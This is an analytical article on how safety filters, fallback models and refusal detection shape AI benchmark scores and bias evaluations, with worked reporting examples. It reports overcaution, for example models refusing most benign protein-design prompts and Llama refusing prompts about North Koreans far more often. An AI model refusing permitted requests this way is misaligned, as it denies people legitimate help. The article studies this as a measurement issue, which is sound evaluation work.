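| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.3% | 59.3% |
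| APEX-SWE, observability tasks | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents (law, banking and consulting) | 43.6% | 43.3% |

In observability tasks, the model has to find faults using logs and other data from running software, which can look like security work. Nearly all the loss came from this one set of tasks, which a stricter filter explains, while a worse model would probably have lost points on all three sets. Mercor attributes the fall to the new classifier but doesn't report how many tasks Opus 4.8 answered, so the evidence is the pattern of the scores. Fable 5 still came first on APEX-SWE overall, with 54.8% against 45.3% for Opus 4.8.

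In August, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to let through everyday questions about health and education. Anthropic's tests showed about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

This kind of update changes scores much more under some scoring rules than others. Suppose a new filter blocked 10% of GPQA Diamond questions instead of 40%. The score that counts refusals as failures would rise from 56% to about 84%, while the blended score would stay near 93%. Someone who tracked only the first score would see a large improvement even though the model hadn't changed. We can't infer the real effect on GPQA Diamond from the 85% reduction, because Anthropic measured it on its products, where questions about blood tests are presumably more common than questions about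 graduate-level science.

The blended score has a different weakness, because it depends on the fallback model. If Opus 5 answers blocked questions better than Opus 4.8 did, Fable 5's blended score rises even if neither Fable 5 nor its filter has changed.

### Fable 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) again reports scores under both rules, this time with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and also gives the number of tasks on which they helped. With those counts, we can work out a third score, for the tasks that Fable 5.1 did alone:

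| Rule | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks' work counts | 85.0% | 22.9% | How well does the combined service do? |
| Tasks with a fallback count as failures | 79.0% | 10.7% | How much of the test does Fable 5.1 complete alone? |
| Only tasks without a fallback | 86.5% | 41.8% | How often does it succeed when the filter doesn't interfere? |

On Terminal-Bench, the fallback models helped on 23 of 267 attempts, 16 of which succeeded, so the three scores are fairly close. On SRE Bench, they helped on 195 of 262 tasks. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 on which it had help (16%). It may be much better at this work than the fallback models, or the filter may have blocked the harder tasks. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores, and the 67 tasks are a small and selective sample.

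Under the second rule, if a classifier interrupts Fable 5.1 near the end of a task, the whole task counts as a failure even if the fallback finishes it correctly.

LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested Fable 5.1 on the day of its release. On one benchmark, the model answered only 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio found it difficult to compare the model with Opus 5 using scores on answered tasks alone, because so few tasks were left and the tasks that each model attempted differed in difficulty. It described examples of better reasoning instead.

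LatchBio also found that the refusal rate depended on the agent software used to run the model. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time with Pi and 16.8% with Claude Code. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, often once it had opened a data file. The classifiers were probably reacting to material that came up during the work as well as to the original question.

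#### Comparing the versions

Vals AI's blended score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 80.52% for Fable 5 in June to 85.02% for Fable 5.1 in September. The new model may have been better, but the filter and the fallback had also changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that its cybersecurity filter blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and Vals AI had added a stronger fallback. $A$, $f$ and $B$ in the formula for the blended score had all changed at once. Comparing scores calculated under different rules would be even more misleading. Fable 5's blended score of 80.52% is higher than Fable 5.1's 79.03% with fallbacks counted as failures, which could make the new version look worse.

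The same problem affects smaller tests. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), which tests models on tasks in the web framework Ruby on Rails, reports that Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and that it now does security work. Some of its advantage over Fable 5 may come from a filter that lets it attempt security tasks.

Fallback rates are also hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis reported a rate of about 8% of tasks for Fable 5 in June, but it gave the rate for Fable 5.1 as a share of output tokens, about 4%. One long task can contain as many tokens as hundreds of short ones, so the lower figure doesn't show that fallbacks became rarer.

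Artificial Analysis' score for Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 53% in June to 55.5% in September. The looser biology filter, a different fallback or a change in how the company ran the test could have contributed. Fable 5.1 scored 66 points on the company's overall index at launch but has 53 in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. Such a large fall for the top model most likely reflects a harder version of the index.

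A safety filter can make it unclear which of two models is more capable, as a comparison of Opus 5 with Fable 5 shows. Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, but *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that its biology and chemistry questions don't go to a fallback model, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in those fields. On one version of the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 scored 61 and Fable 5 with its fallback scored 60. Opus 5 may have scored higher because it is as capable as Fable 5, or because it answered science questions that a weaker model answered in Fable 5's place.

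Two comparisons avoid most of this confusion. Anthropic runs its capability tests on Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 without such a filter, so a difference between their scores on the same version of a test comes from the models themselves. To measure the filter's effect, an evaluator can test the same weights before and after a filter update, as Mercor did in June and July, and record which model answered each item.

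## How are refusals detected, and which cases disappear with them?

Evaluators usually find refusals with a list of phrases, a length limit, a judge model or a code that the provider sends with the response. All four methods miss some refusals, and the first three also mistake some answers for refusals. These errors can occur mostly with one model, one language or questions about one group of people. If the evaluator then drops the refusals, the results can omit a real difference in how a model treats two groups.

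### Phrase lists

The simplest detector searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same text, but a broad list flags ordinary answers. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on defending models against malicious retraining, uses six phrases, including "cannot" and "it is not", and counts a response as a refusal if it contains any of them. That rule would count as a refusal an explanation that 7 is odd because "it is not divisible by 2".

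More specific phrases produce the opposite error, missing real refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in 32 models, two people labelled 200 responses and found 94 refusals. A standard list of 31 phrases caught 53 of them and wrongly flagged about four other responses. It missed the other 41 mostly because the models had declined indirectly. The list would have put the refusal rate at about 29% instead of the true 47%. A refusal classifier caught 87 but also flagged 13 responses that weren't refusals. Its rate of 50% was close partly because these false flags offset the seven refusals it missed.

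Phrase lists detect refusals more accurately when models refuse in standard wording. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 141 prompts about protein design. On a sample of 150 responses, a rule that searched the first 600 characters for strong refusal phrases agreed with a panel of three judge models 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the rule missed.

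An error that affects one model more than another distorts the comparison between them. In *UAQFact*, Tan, Shao and colleagues (2025) used phrase matching to detect abstentions on unanswerable questions, then had people check 900 responses from each of four models. Phrase matching overstated the abstention rate by only 2 points on average. Both methods gave 38.9% for Qwen2.5, but for Mistral phrase matching gave 47.3% and the human check gave 41.2%. Phrase matching therefore widened the gap between the two models from about 2 points to about 8.

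Punctuation can cause a phrase-matching detector to miss refusals. Computers treat straight and curly apostrophes as different characters, so a search for "can't" typed with one won't find it typed with the other. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, converted curly apostrophes to straight ones before matching. The conversion affected 134 responses from OpenAI's o3 and none from GPT-4o, so without it the detector could have missed refusals only from o3.

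### Length limits and stop codes

Some evaluators also count very short responses as refusals. This can't work where a correct answer is a single letter or number. It would also count the empty responses that Claude sometimes gives after using a tool, although Anthropic says these carry the code for a normal ending. A length rule also misses long refusals. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests of two models in ten languages by government AI institutes. In most languages, refusals included reasons or legal alternatives, so they could run to several paragraphs.

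A provider's stop code is the most reliable evidence that its safety filter intervened, but it doesn't cover refusals that the model writes itself. An evaluator who counted only the codes would report a refusal rate of zero for a model that declined every request in its own words. The codes are also easy to overlook. Anthropic's API lists a blocked request in a batch as "succeeded". In the company's service for running agents, a blocked turn can have "end_turn", the normal code, as its stop reason, with the refusal recorded in a different field.

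Weidener and colleagues recorded a provider's block directly as a refusal and sent the remaining responses to the judges. This avoids asking a judge to interpret an error message and still catches refusals that the model wrote itself.

### Judge models

A judge model reads the whole response, so it can recognise a refusal that contains none of the usual phrases. Li and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on 95 of 100 responses. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained classifier agreed with the human consensus 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The test included harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which makes refusals harder to label. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) warns that ready-made classifiers may not recognise how a particular application refuses, because their training data are generic.

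People also disagree about many of the responses that detectors still get wrong. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared a majority vote of three detectors with three human annotators on 50 responses. The vote matched the annotators on all 39 responses they labeled unanimously. On five of the other 11, it called the response a refusal when two of the three annotators did not. A better judge can't settle these cases without a definition of refusal, so *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave its judge written rules. Under these rules, a vague deflection with no content is a refusal, but a request for missing information is ambiguous.

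Judges can be much less reliable outside English. Vij and colleagues found that their judge disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. They disagreed most often over responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted as safe.

The form of a refusal also varies between languages. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided direct rejections, which would be impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes offered a harmless alternative without saying no. A list of translated phrases such as "I cannot" would miss these refusals, so it could make a model look more compliant in Cantonese than in English even if it refused equally often in both.

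### Partial refusals

Many responses fall between an answer and a refusal. Weidener and colleagues used five levels, and their 13,389 responses divided as follows:

| Level | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Full compliance | 52.8% |
| Partial compliance (leaves out important parts, with caveats) | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal (deflects, or answers a narrower question) | 1.1% |
| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
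| No usable response | 1.3% |

The refusal rate is 30.2% counting direct and indirect refusals, 31.5% with unusable responses added, and 47.3% with partial compliance added as well. The paper's methods section defines the main rate as direct refusals plus unusable responses, but its results use direct plus indirect refusals. The two rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points here because indirect refusals and unusable responses are both rare.

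Benchmarks also differ in how they score partial answers. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) used two tests of whether models refuse harmless requests. One counts a safe partial answer as a success and the other counts a partial refusal as an error, so the same response could improve one score and worsen the other.

Himmelreich's data show how much the definition can matter. He asked GPT-4o 1,000 times whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves five. In 299 responses, the model began with refusal wording and then discussed the dilemma without choosing. He classified these responses in two ways, and the last row below follows from his figures:

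| Response | Only terse refusals count | Any refusal wording counts |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30.3% | 30.3% |
| No | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| Discussion without a clear answer | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| Refusal | 13.7% | 43.6% |
| Yes, after dropping refusals | 35% | 54% |

GPT-4o favours pulling the lever in about a third of its responses if refusals are counted, and in more than half if they are dropped. Himmelreich kept the refusals in, and they explained the result. When he described the trolley problem instead of referring to it by name, GPT-4o said yes in all 100 runs. The model's reluctance was a reaction to the wording of the question and is weak evidence of its moral views.

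### Which check comes first

When a response contains both an answer and a refusal phrase, and the scoring software stops at the first rule that matches, the order of the rules decides how the response counts. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) asked audio models whether recorded speakers, all children under 13, were over 13 or over 18. The software checked for "yes" or "no" at the start of the response before checking for refusal phrases. In the reverse order, a reply like "NO, the child says 'I can't find my shoe'" could have counted as a refusal.

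The order of the checks affected 38 of the 23,544 responses, and no error rate changed by more than 0.2 points. The effect was small because the prompt told the models to begin with "yes" or "no", which made answers easy to recognise. Without a fixed format, the software has more trouble telling an answer from a refusal. Checking the content first is also safer for harmful requests, since models sometimes say they refuse and then comply.

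In the same study, how non-answers were treated mattered far more than the order. On six-second clips, GPT-4o Audio Preview misclassified children as over 13 in 42.5% of its valid answers. About two thirds of attempts produced no valid answer, because of refusals and technical errors such as rate limits. A product that treated those speakers as children would have an error rate of 14.7%, compared with 80.1% if it treated them as adults. The model's successor, gpt-audio, refused all 924 attempts at each of the two questions, so its error rate would be 0% or 100% depending on the same choice, and neither figure would show whether it can tell a child from an adult.

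Non-answers can also be symptoms of a fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash at first refused to estimate an age for 16.7% of one set of clips. For the rest, it gave confident estimates that averaged 37, although the children were about 7. Stewart and colleagues found that a software library had encoded the audio twice, which made the data unreadable to the model. The refusals stopped after a library update. gpt-audio sometimes replied with an offer to help and a request for the clip, which the researchers had already sent. Such a reply may mean that the audio never reached the model, and a list of refusal phrases could easily miss it.

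### Refusals that fall on one group

The most serious loss occurs when a model refuses questions about one group more often than questions about another. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to this difference in refusal rates in an ordinary bias evaluation, where evaluators often drop refusals before scoring (*Refusal Is Not Scored*).

Three small models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral) each answered two versions of 60 prompts about American or North Korean people with various mental health conditions, for a total of 360 responses. These prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. Another 360 responses came from prompts about what action to take, for example on a request for housing assistance.

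The filter flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. The length rule caught nothing that the phrases had missed. In the first set, the filter flagged 67 responses, of which 63 were refusals when a researcher checked them by hand. The other four were long, substantive answers that happened to contain one of the phrases. In the second set, it found 91 refusals. Llama produced every refusal in both sets:

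| Llama's refusals | North Korean prompts | American prompts | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 | 1.52 to 3.31 |
| Second set | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 | 1.51 to 2.07 |

The second ratio depended on how the filter handled apostrophes. In 20 refusals of North Korean prompts, Llama had written "can't" with a curly apostrophe, which the original search didn't match. Without the correction, the filter would have found only 71 refusals and a ratio of 1.15, nearly erasing the difference between the groups. The 20 missed refusals would also have been scored for bias as if they were answers.

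#### Putting the refusals back

Kashif and colleagues then scored the responses, with and without the refusals, using seven instruments: two dictionaries of biased or hurtful words (Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex), a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four judge models. The table gives the North Korean result divided by the American one, so a figure above 1 means the instrument measured more bias in responses about North Koreans.

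| Instrument | First set, answers only | First set, with refusals | Second set, answers only | Second set, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Llama judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | Flagged nothing | Flagged nothing |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |

With the first three instruments, including refusals lowered the measured bias against the group that Llama refused more often. The uncertainty is large, especially for the Mistral judge, whose ratio of 4.96 has an interval from 2.35 to 16.17. But one would expect this direction, since these instruments rate most refusals as harmless.

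HurtLex seems to have detected the problem only by accident, because it splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on its list of hurtful words. Without that entry, the ratios with refusals included fall to 0.77 and 0.97. The other three instruments couldn't discriminate, because the toxicity classifier flagged no refusals and two judges from the Gemma family flagged most responses of any kind.

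#### Why a better judge wouldn't help

Suppose a model refuses a share $r_g$ of the prompts about group $g$. If an instrument gives its answers an average bias score of $m_g$ and its refusals a score of $s$, the group's overall score is

$$(1-r_g)\,m_g + r_g\,s.$$

Dropping refusals leaves only $m_g$, the average score of the remaining answers about group $g$, so the refusal rate has no effect on the result. Keeping them with a score of $s = 0$ lowers the result more for the group with more refusals. If 30% of the answers about each group are biased, and the model refuses 20% of prompts about one group and 70% about the other, dropping refusals gives 30% for both groups, while scoring them as 0 gives 24% and 9%.

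The unfairness lies in how often the model refuses prompts about each group, which a judge can't determine from a single response, even when it has the group the prompt was about. The Llama judge flagged 17 of the 154 refusals, and in 10 of them it cited the refusal itself as a harm. But it applied the same reasoning to refusals of American prompts, so it couldn't identify the difference. Combining several judges doesn't help, because each one still evaluates a single response. A refusal detector also reads one response at a time, but counting its results by group reveals the difference.

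That count depends on how partial refusals are classified. In the first set, the models began 28 responses about Americans and 8 about North Koreans with a disclaimer that they were an AI, and then answered. If those responses counted as refusals, there would be 48 refusals for Americans and 51 for North Koreans, and the ratio would fall from 2.15 to 1.06. Kashif and colleagues recommend a separate category for responses that disclaim and then answer. *Blind Refusal* (2026) used three categories (helps, deflects and refuses outright) for a similar reason, and its judge agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other.

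These results show that an evaluation can miss a large difference in refusals, but they don't show how common such differences are. Only one of the three models refused, and all three are small. The refusals may also reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea rather than bias against a nationality. But Kashif and colleagues cite earlier work in which Llama 2 refused harmless prompts far more often when they contained names associated with Muslims than names associated with White people.

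### How 37 refusals removed five profiles

In the personality study described earlier, *The Illusion of Debiasing*, 37 refusals among 1,500 answers left only 10 of 15 profiles usable. A profile was lost only if at least three refusals fell on the same trait. If the 37 refusals had been scattered at random, fewer than one profile would have been lost on average. The loss of five suggests that the model refused particular questions repeatedly, or refused much more in some runs than in others, so the missing profiles probably weren't a random third of the data.

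All five lost profiles came from runs in which the model had no assigned personality, and these runs were the baseline for every comparison. The same model refused nothing when the researchers told it to act as someone who scored high on a trait. The comparisons therefore set complete groups of 15 profiles against a baseline of the 10 that remained after filtering.

### The case for filtering

It still makes sense to drop refusals before scoring content, because a reply like "I can't assist with that request" has no content to score. An instrument that scores it anyway may return noise, as HurtLex did when it matched the word "can". A refusal also doesn't reveal a moral view or a personality trait, so filling in a value for it would invent data. Kashif and colleagues accept this argument but object to discarding refusals without counting them.

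They propose reporting the refusal rate for each group alongside the amount of bias in the responses that the model completed. For Llama in the first set, the reported refusal rates would be 72% for North Korean prompts and 33% for American ones. The bias measurement would use the filtered responses as before, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide how biased a refusal is.

The first result depends on how accurately the detector identifies refusals, and in this study a single character was enough to hide most of the difference. Like other answered-only scores, the second result leaves out refusals, so it covers 40 of Llama's 60 American prompts but only 17 of its 60 North Korean ones.

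## How should runs, votes and refusals be reported?

A report should let a reader repeat the evaluation and recalculate its score under a different rule. This requires a short description of the method, and the counts of correct, wrong and refused responses before any filtering. Most of this is already in the evaluator's logs, so publishing it takes little extra work.

### A worked report

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 science questions, 150 on physics and 50 on biology, and runs each one five times. The method part of a complete report on this hypothetical test might look like this:

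| Entry | Example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and access route | Exact version name, developer's own API, 1–2 December 2026 | Providers can serve the same model differently, and filters and defaults change over time |
| Settings passed | System prompt in full, medium effort, 8,000-token limit | Each of these can change the answers |
| Settings left to default | Temperature and top-p; provider doesn't publish the values | Readers can see which settings the evaluator didn't control |
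| Number of runs | Five per item | A single run can't show how much results vary |
| Combination rule and ties | Average of five; also a majority vote, with refusals as votes against, so no ties | The rule determines what the score estimates |
| Interval | 95%, for new items, with each item's runs treated as one unit | An interval for these 200 items alone would be much narrower |
| Refusal definition | The model declines or a filter blocks the request; a disclaimer followed by an answer counts as an answer | Partial refusals can move the rate by many points |
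| Refusal detector | Provider's stop code, then a named judge model that matched human labels on 97 of 100 responses | Detectors make mistakes, sometimes more often for one model or group |
| Retries and fallbacks | Seven timed-out requests resent; no refused request resent; fallback off | Both can replace a refusal with an answer |

The results part starts from counts:

| | Physics | Biology | All |
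|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 529 | 87 | 616 |
| Wrong or unreadable | 206 | 58 | 264 |
| Refused by the model | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Blocked by the filter | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Refusal rate | 2.0% | 42.0% | 12.0% |
| All-items score | 70.5% | 34.8% | 61.6% |
| Answered-only score | 72.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Worst-case bounds | 70.5–72.5% | 34.8–76.8% | 61.6–73.6% |

Assuming plausible variation between items, the 95% interval around the all-items score would be about 56% to 67%. This interval accounts for random variation in the choice of questions and between runs, but not for the missing answers.

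The overall refusal rate of 12% doesn't describe either subject well. Refusals hardly affect the physics result, but the bounds for biology are 42 points apart, and the test can't show whether the model is better or worse at biology than at physics. The same breakdown works for any groups an evaluator wants to compare, such as the nationalities in Kashif and colleagues' prompts.

Counting the model's refusals separately from the filter's shows how much the score could change without a new model. Evaluators can't always separate the two. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals in their protein-design test had the same reason label, "safety policy". They attribute the high refusal rate to Anthropic's whole access route, which may combine training with filters, rather than to the model's weights alone. Evaluators who can't tell whether the model or a filter refused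 should say so in the report.

#### Refused every time or only sometimes

The 120 refusals could have come from 24 items that the model refused in all five runs, or from 120 items that it refused once each. A user could get past most refusals of the once-each kind by asking again. One more table separates the cases:

| Items | Number of items | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Never refused | 164 | 0 |
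| Refused in some runs | 24 | 60 |
| Refused in every run | 12 | 60 |

The evaluator has no evidence about ability on the 12 items that the model refused all five times. Five refusals also don't prove that the model would always refuse an item.

The report should also state the retry policy, because retries can change the refusal rate. If the evaluator had resent each refused request until the model answered, the 60 refusals on the partly refused items would have disappeared, and the refusal rate would have halved to 6%.

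Partly refused items also make the answered-only score ambiguous. Dividing all correct responses by all answered ones gives 616/880, or 70.0%. Evaluation software may instead average the answered runs within each item, then across items. If the 24 partly refused items average 50% and the 164 others average 71.5%, that method gives 68.7%, because a partly refused item then has the same weight as one with five answers. Both methods are reasonable, so the report has to specify which one it uses.

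#### Entries that look like formalities

Leaving the system prompt out of a report can hide a large effect on refusal rates. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of their prompts with different system prompts. Amazon Nova Pro refused none with no system prompt or with one that described a research setting. Its refusal rate was 86.7% when the system prompt told it to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents. Claude Opus 4.7's refusal rate stayed between 94% and 100% throughout.

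The refusal definition and the detector mattered just as much in that test. With no system prompt, DeepSeek R1 had a refusal rate of 15.0%, or 93.3% if responses labelled "unusable" counted as refusals. Most of that gap came from one faulty judge model out of the three. It had applied the "unusable" label to 58% of the responses it read, and a manual check found that many of these were long technical answers.

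Weidener and colleagues left unusable responses out of the rate for that reason, but also published the rate with them included. However, the paper defines its main refusal rate one way in the methods, another in the results, and a third in the supplement, which counts direct refusals, indirect refusals and unusable responses. The choice hardly matters in the main results, but in the rerun it changed one model's rate by 78 points.

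Detectors also become unavailable. When Weidener and colleagues added newer models to their public leaderboard, they could no longer use two of the three original judges, and they mark the affected rows with a warning. An evaluator who keeps the response texts can relabel them with the new judges.

### What an item-by-run table makes possible

The most useful thing to publish alongside the report is a table with one row per response, or 1,000 rows for the worked example. Each row needs the item's identifier and topic, the run number, the outcome (correct, wrong, unreadable or refused), the source of any refusal, and the name of the model that produced the response.

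Other people could then calculate:

- the all-items and answered-only scores, and the bounds, for any topic or group;
- a majority or plurality vote with a different rule for ties and refusals;
- the chance of at least one success, or of success every time, in up to five attempts;
- intervals for new items or for the fixed set;
- a paired comparison with another model that answered the same items, or a comparison on the items that both answered.

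None of these can be recovered from an overall percentage. Item averages would be enough for some of them, but a plurality vote over answers also requires the answer extracted from each run. NIST used item-level results from 22 models on three benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source contributed to the variance in scores, which a reader couldn't have done from the published averages.

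If the table includes the full responses, others can check the refusal detector and the scorer too. But publishing the text can leak a benchmark's questions into future training data, and on a biosecurity test it may be dangerous. Weidener and colleagues found a workable compromise for 15 clearly harmful prompts. They withheld the prompts and responses but published identifiers, each model's refusal classifications, and a digital fingerprint of each prompt, so that an approved researcher who obtains the text can check that it matches. For their main test, each row of results includes the response text, the run number and a measure of how well the judges agreed.

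A response table should also give the expected number of responses, so that readers can tell how many are missing. Weidener and colleagues ran 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models, which should have produced 13,395 responses. They report 13,389 because six requests timed out, too few to matter here.

### How evaluation software combines the runs

An evaluator who uses software to combine runs needs to report which rule the software applied, because it may differ from the one the evaluator intended. Besides averages, votes and success rates, Inspect offers the median, a pass mark of at least $k$ correct runs, and a list of every run's score. Inspect can apply several rules to the same runs, so reporting an average alongside a vote takes no extra model calls.

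Changing the number of runs from the command line doesn't change the rule for combining their scores. If a test's author chose the most common score, an evaluator who raises the number of runs from one to five will get the most common of the five scores, but may expect their average.

The strict majority can drop an item from the average when some runs have no score. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the software's reference page, an unscored run still counts toward the total. Suppose an item has two correct runs, one wrong run and two refusals that the scorer left unscored. Neither correct nor wrong has three of the five votes, so the item gets no score and is left out of the average. A pass mark of at least three correct runs would instead give the item a 0 and keep it in the denominator. The worked report describes this second kind of vote.

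Inspect has also changed how it combines grades from a panel of judge models by default. It used to take the most common grade and break ties by the order in which the evaluator listed the judges. It now requires the same grade from more than half of the judges and otherwise leaves the item unscored. The same evaluation code could therefore produce different scores under different versions of Inspect, so a complete report includes the version number.

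Evaluators often store extra information, such as whether the model refused, in a field called metadata. When Inspect combines runs with its built-in rules, it keeps only the first run's metadata. A custom metric that reads a refusal flag from there would report the first run's refusal rate as if it covered all five. Inspect's guidance is to put anything that needs averaging in the score itself.

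The software's frequency metric is better for this purpose. It reports the share of scored responses with each label and always uses the individual runs, even when the main score is a vote. An evaluator who labels responses as correct, wrong, unreadable or refused would get the results table directly from it. Another option splits a metric by topic or group.

The combination rule can change a refusal rate as much as an accuracy score. LatticeFlow's *Per-sample Trials*, documentation for a commercial evaluation tool, gives an example with three items that a model refused in four, three and five of five runs. The tool averages by default, which gives a refusal rate of 80%. Its other options would produce quite different rates from the same 15 responses:

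| Rule for each item | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Average of the runs | 80% |
| Highest value (refused at least once) | 100% |
| Lowest value (refused every time) | 33% |

### What current guidance covers

Poor documentation makes evaluations harder to reuse. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), which describes a shared collection of tests for Inspect, lists incomplete descriptions of methods among the main difficulties in reproducing results.

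In July 2026, NAAIMES published the most detailed official guidance on these choices. NAAIMES tells evaluators to document and justify the temperature and top-p, report reasoning effort next to the results, and record the provider, the number of trials and how they combined the trials. Evaluators should also document whether safeguards were on, any attempts to bypass them, and the uncertainty of the result. NAAIMES recommends keeping complete logs for the tested model and any judge, along with the exact version of the code.

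That covers most of the method table, but not refusals. The guidance suggests searching logs for refusal phrases to find problems and recommends checking model-based detectors against human labels. Refusal testing and interpreting results are outside its scope. It gives no rule for whether refusals stay in the denominator, so two evaluators could follow its advice on settings, trials and scoring and still report 61.6% and 70.0% for the same 1,000 responses.

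NIST's draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, which also covers reporting, is voluntary, and the comment period closed on 31 March 2026. NIST asked commenters which of its practices were already established and which were only emerging, so the agency itself doesn't treat the list as settled. It has since turned to other kinds of evaluation. In August it released a draft method for organisations to design their own assessments, as ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports. In November came NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft about uplift, the extent to which AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. ("SI" is the US government's current term for AI.)

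The EU has a stricter requirement. According to NAAIMES, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as internal and external validity. An evaluator could hardly demonstrate reproducibility without reporting settings and runs, but the requirement, as NAAIMES describes it, sets a general aim and doesn't list what to report.

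Blackwell and colleagues propose a shorter list of what to report: the benchmark's size, the model and its version, the API, the parameters, the number of repeats, the date and the method for calculating uncertainty. The date matters partly because some services can update a model automatically. Their list omits refusals and safeguards, although they mention that they switched off content filtering for the OpenAI models they tested.

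The UK AI Security Institute mainly contributes the software and its documentation, which show evaluators how to calculate many of the numbers in a good report. If evaluators skip missing values, two tests can have different standard errors just because one had more of them, so the institute recommends counting missing values as zero when the evaluator wants a constant denominator. The evaluator still decides whether a refusal counts as missing.

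### Why a refusal rate isn't a safety score

Ranking models by their reported refusal rates would be a mistake, as Weidener and colleagues' benchmark, RefusalBench, shows. Its 141 prompts form 47 sets of three. Each set asks for the same kind of protein-design work on a harmless human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms (dual-use). Across 19 models given the same prompts, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

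Kimi might look like the safest model, but it refused 91.5% of the benign prompts as well. To measure whether a model refuses the right prompts, the researchers used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

$$J = \text{refusal rate on prompts to refuse} - \text{refusal rate on prompts to answer}$$

A model that refuses everything has a J of 0, and so does one that refuses nothing. Perfect separation gives 1, and a negative value means that the model refuses the acceptable prompts more often. The table shows J calculated in two ways, first with the dual-use prompts as the ones to refuse, and then with the 15 clearly harmful prompts:

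| Model | Overall refusal rate | Benign | Dual-use | J, dual-use | J, clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
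| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 ranked seventh by refusal rate but first by J. Refusal rates can also mislead when comparing versions of the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many benign prompts. Its overall refusal rate was 16 points higher, which could be mistaken for an improvement in safety.

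J depends heavily on which prompts the evaluator thinks a model should refuse. The dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so a biologist could reasonably argue that a good model should answer many of them. On that view, Gemini's low J of 0.13 isn't a failing, and its score of 0.92 on the clearly harmful prompts is the better measure. But that score comes from only 15 prompts, and a phrase-matching rule labelled the responses, whereas the main test used judge models. The rule misses hedged refusals, which may partly explain GPT-5.4 Mini's low score.

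The paper uses the dual-use version of J for its main analysis, while the project's leaderboard shows the clearly harmful version, labeled as the paper's headline metric. A reader who sees 0.79 for Grok in one and 0.97 in the other might think the model had changed.

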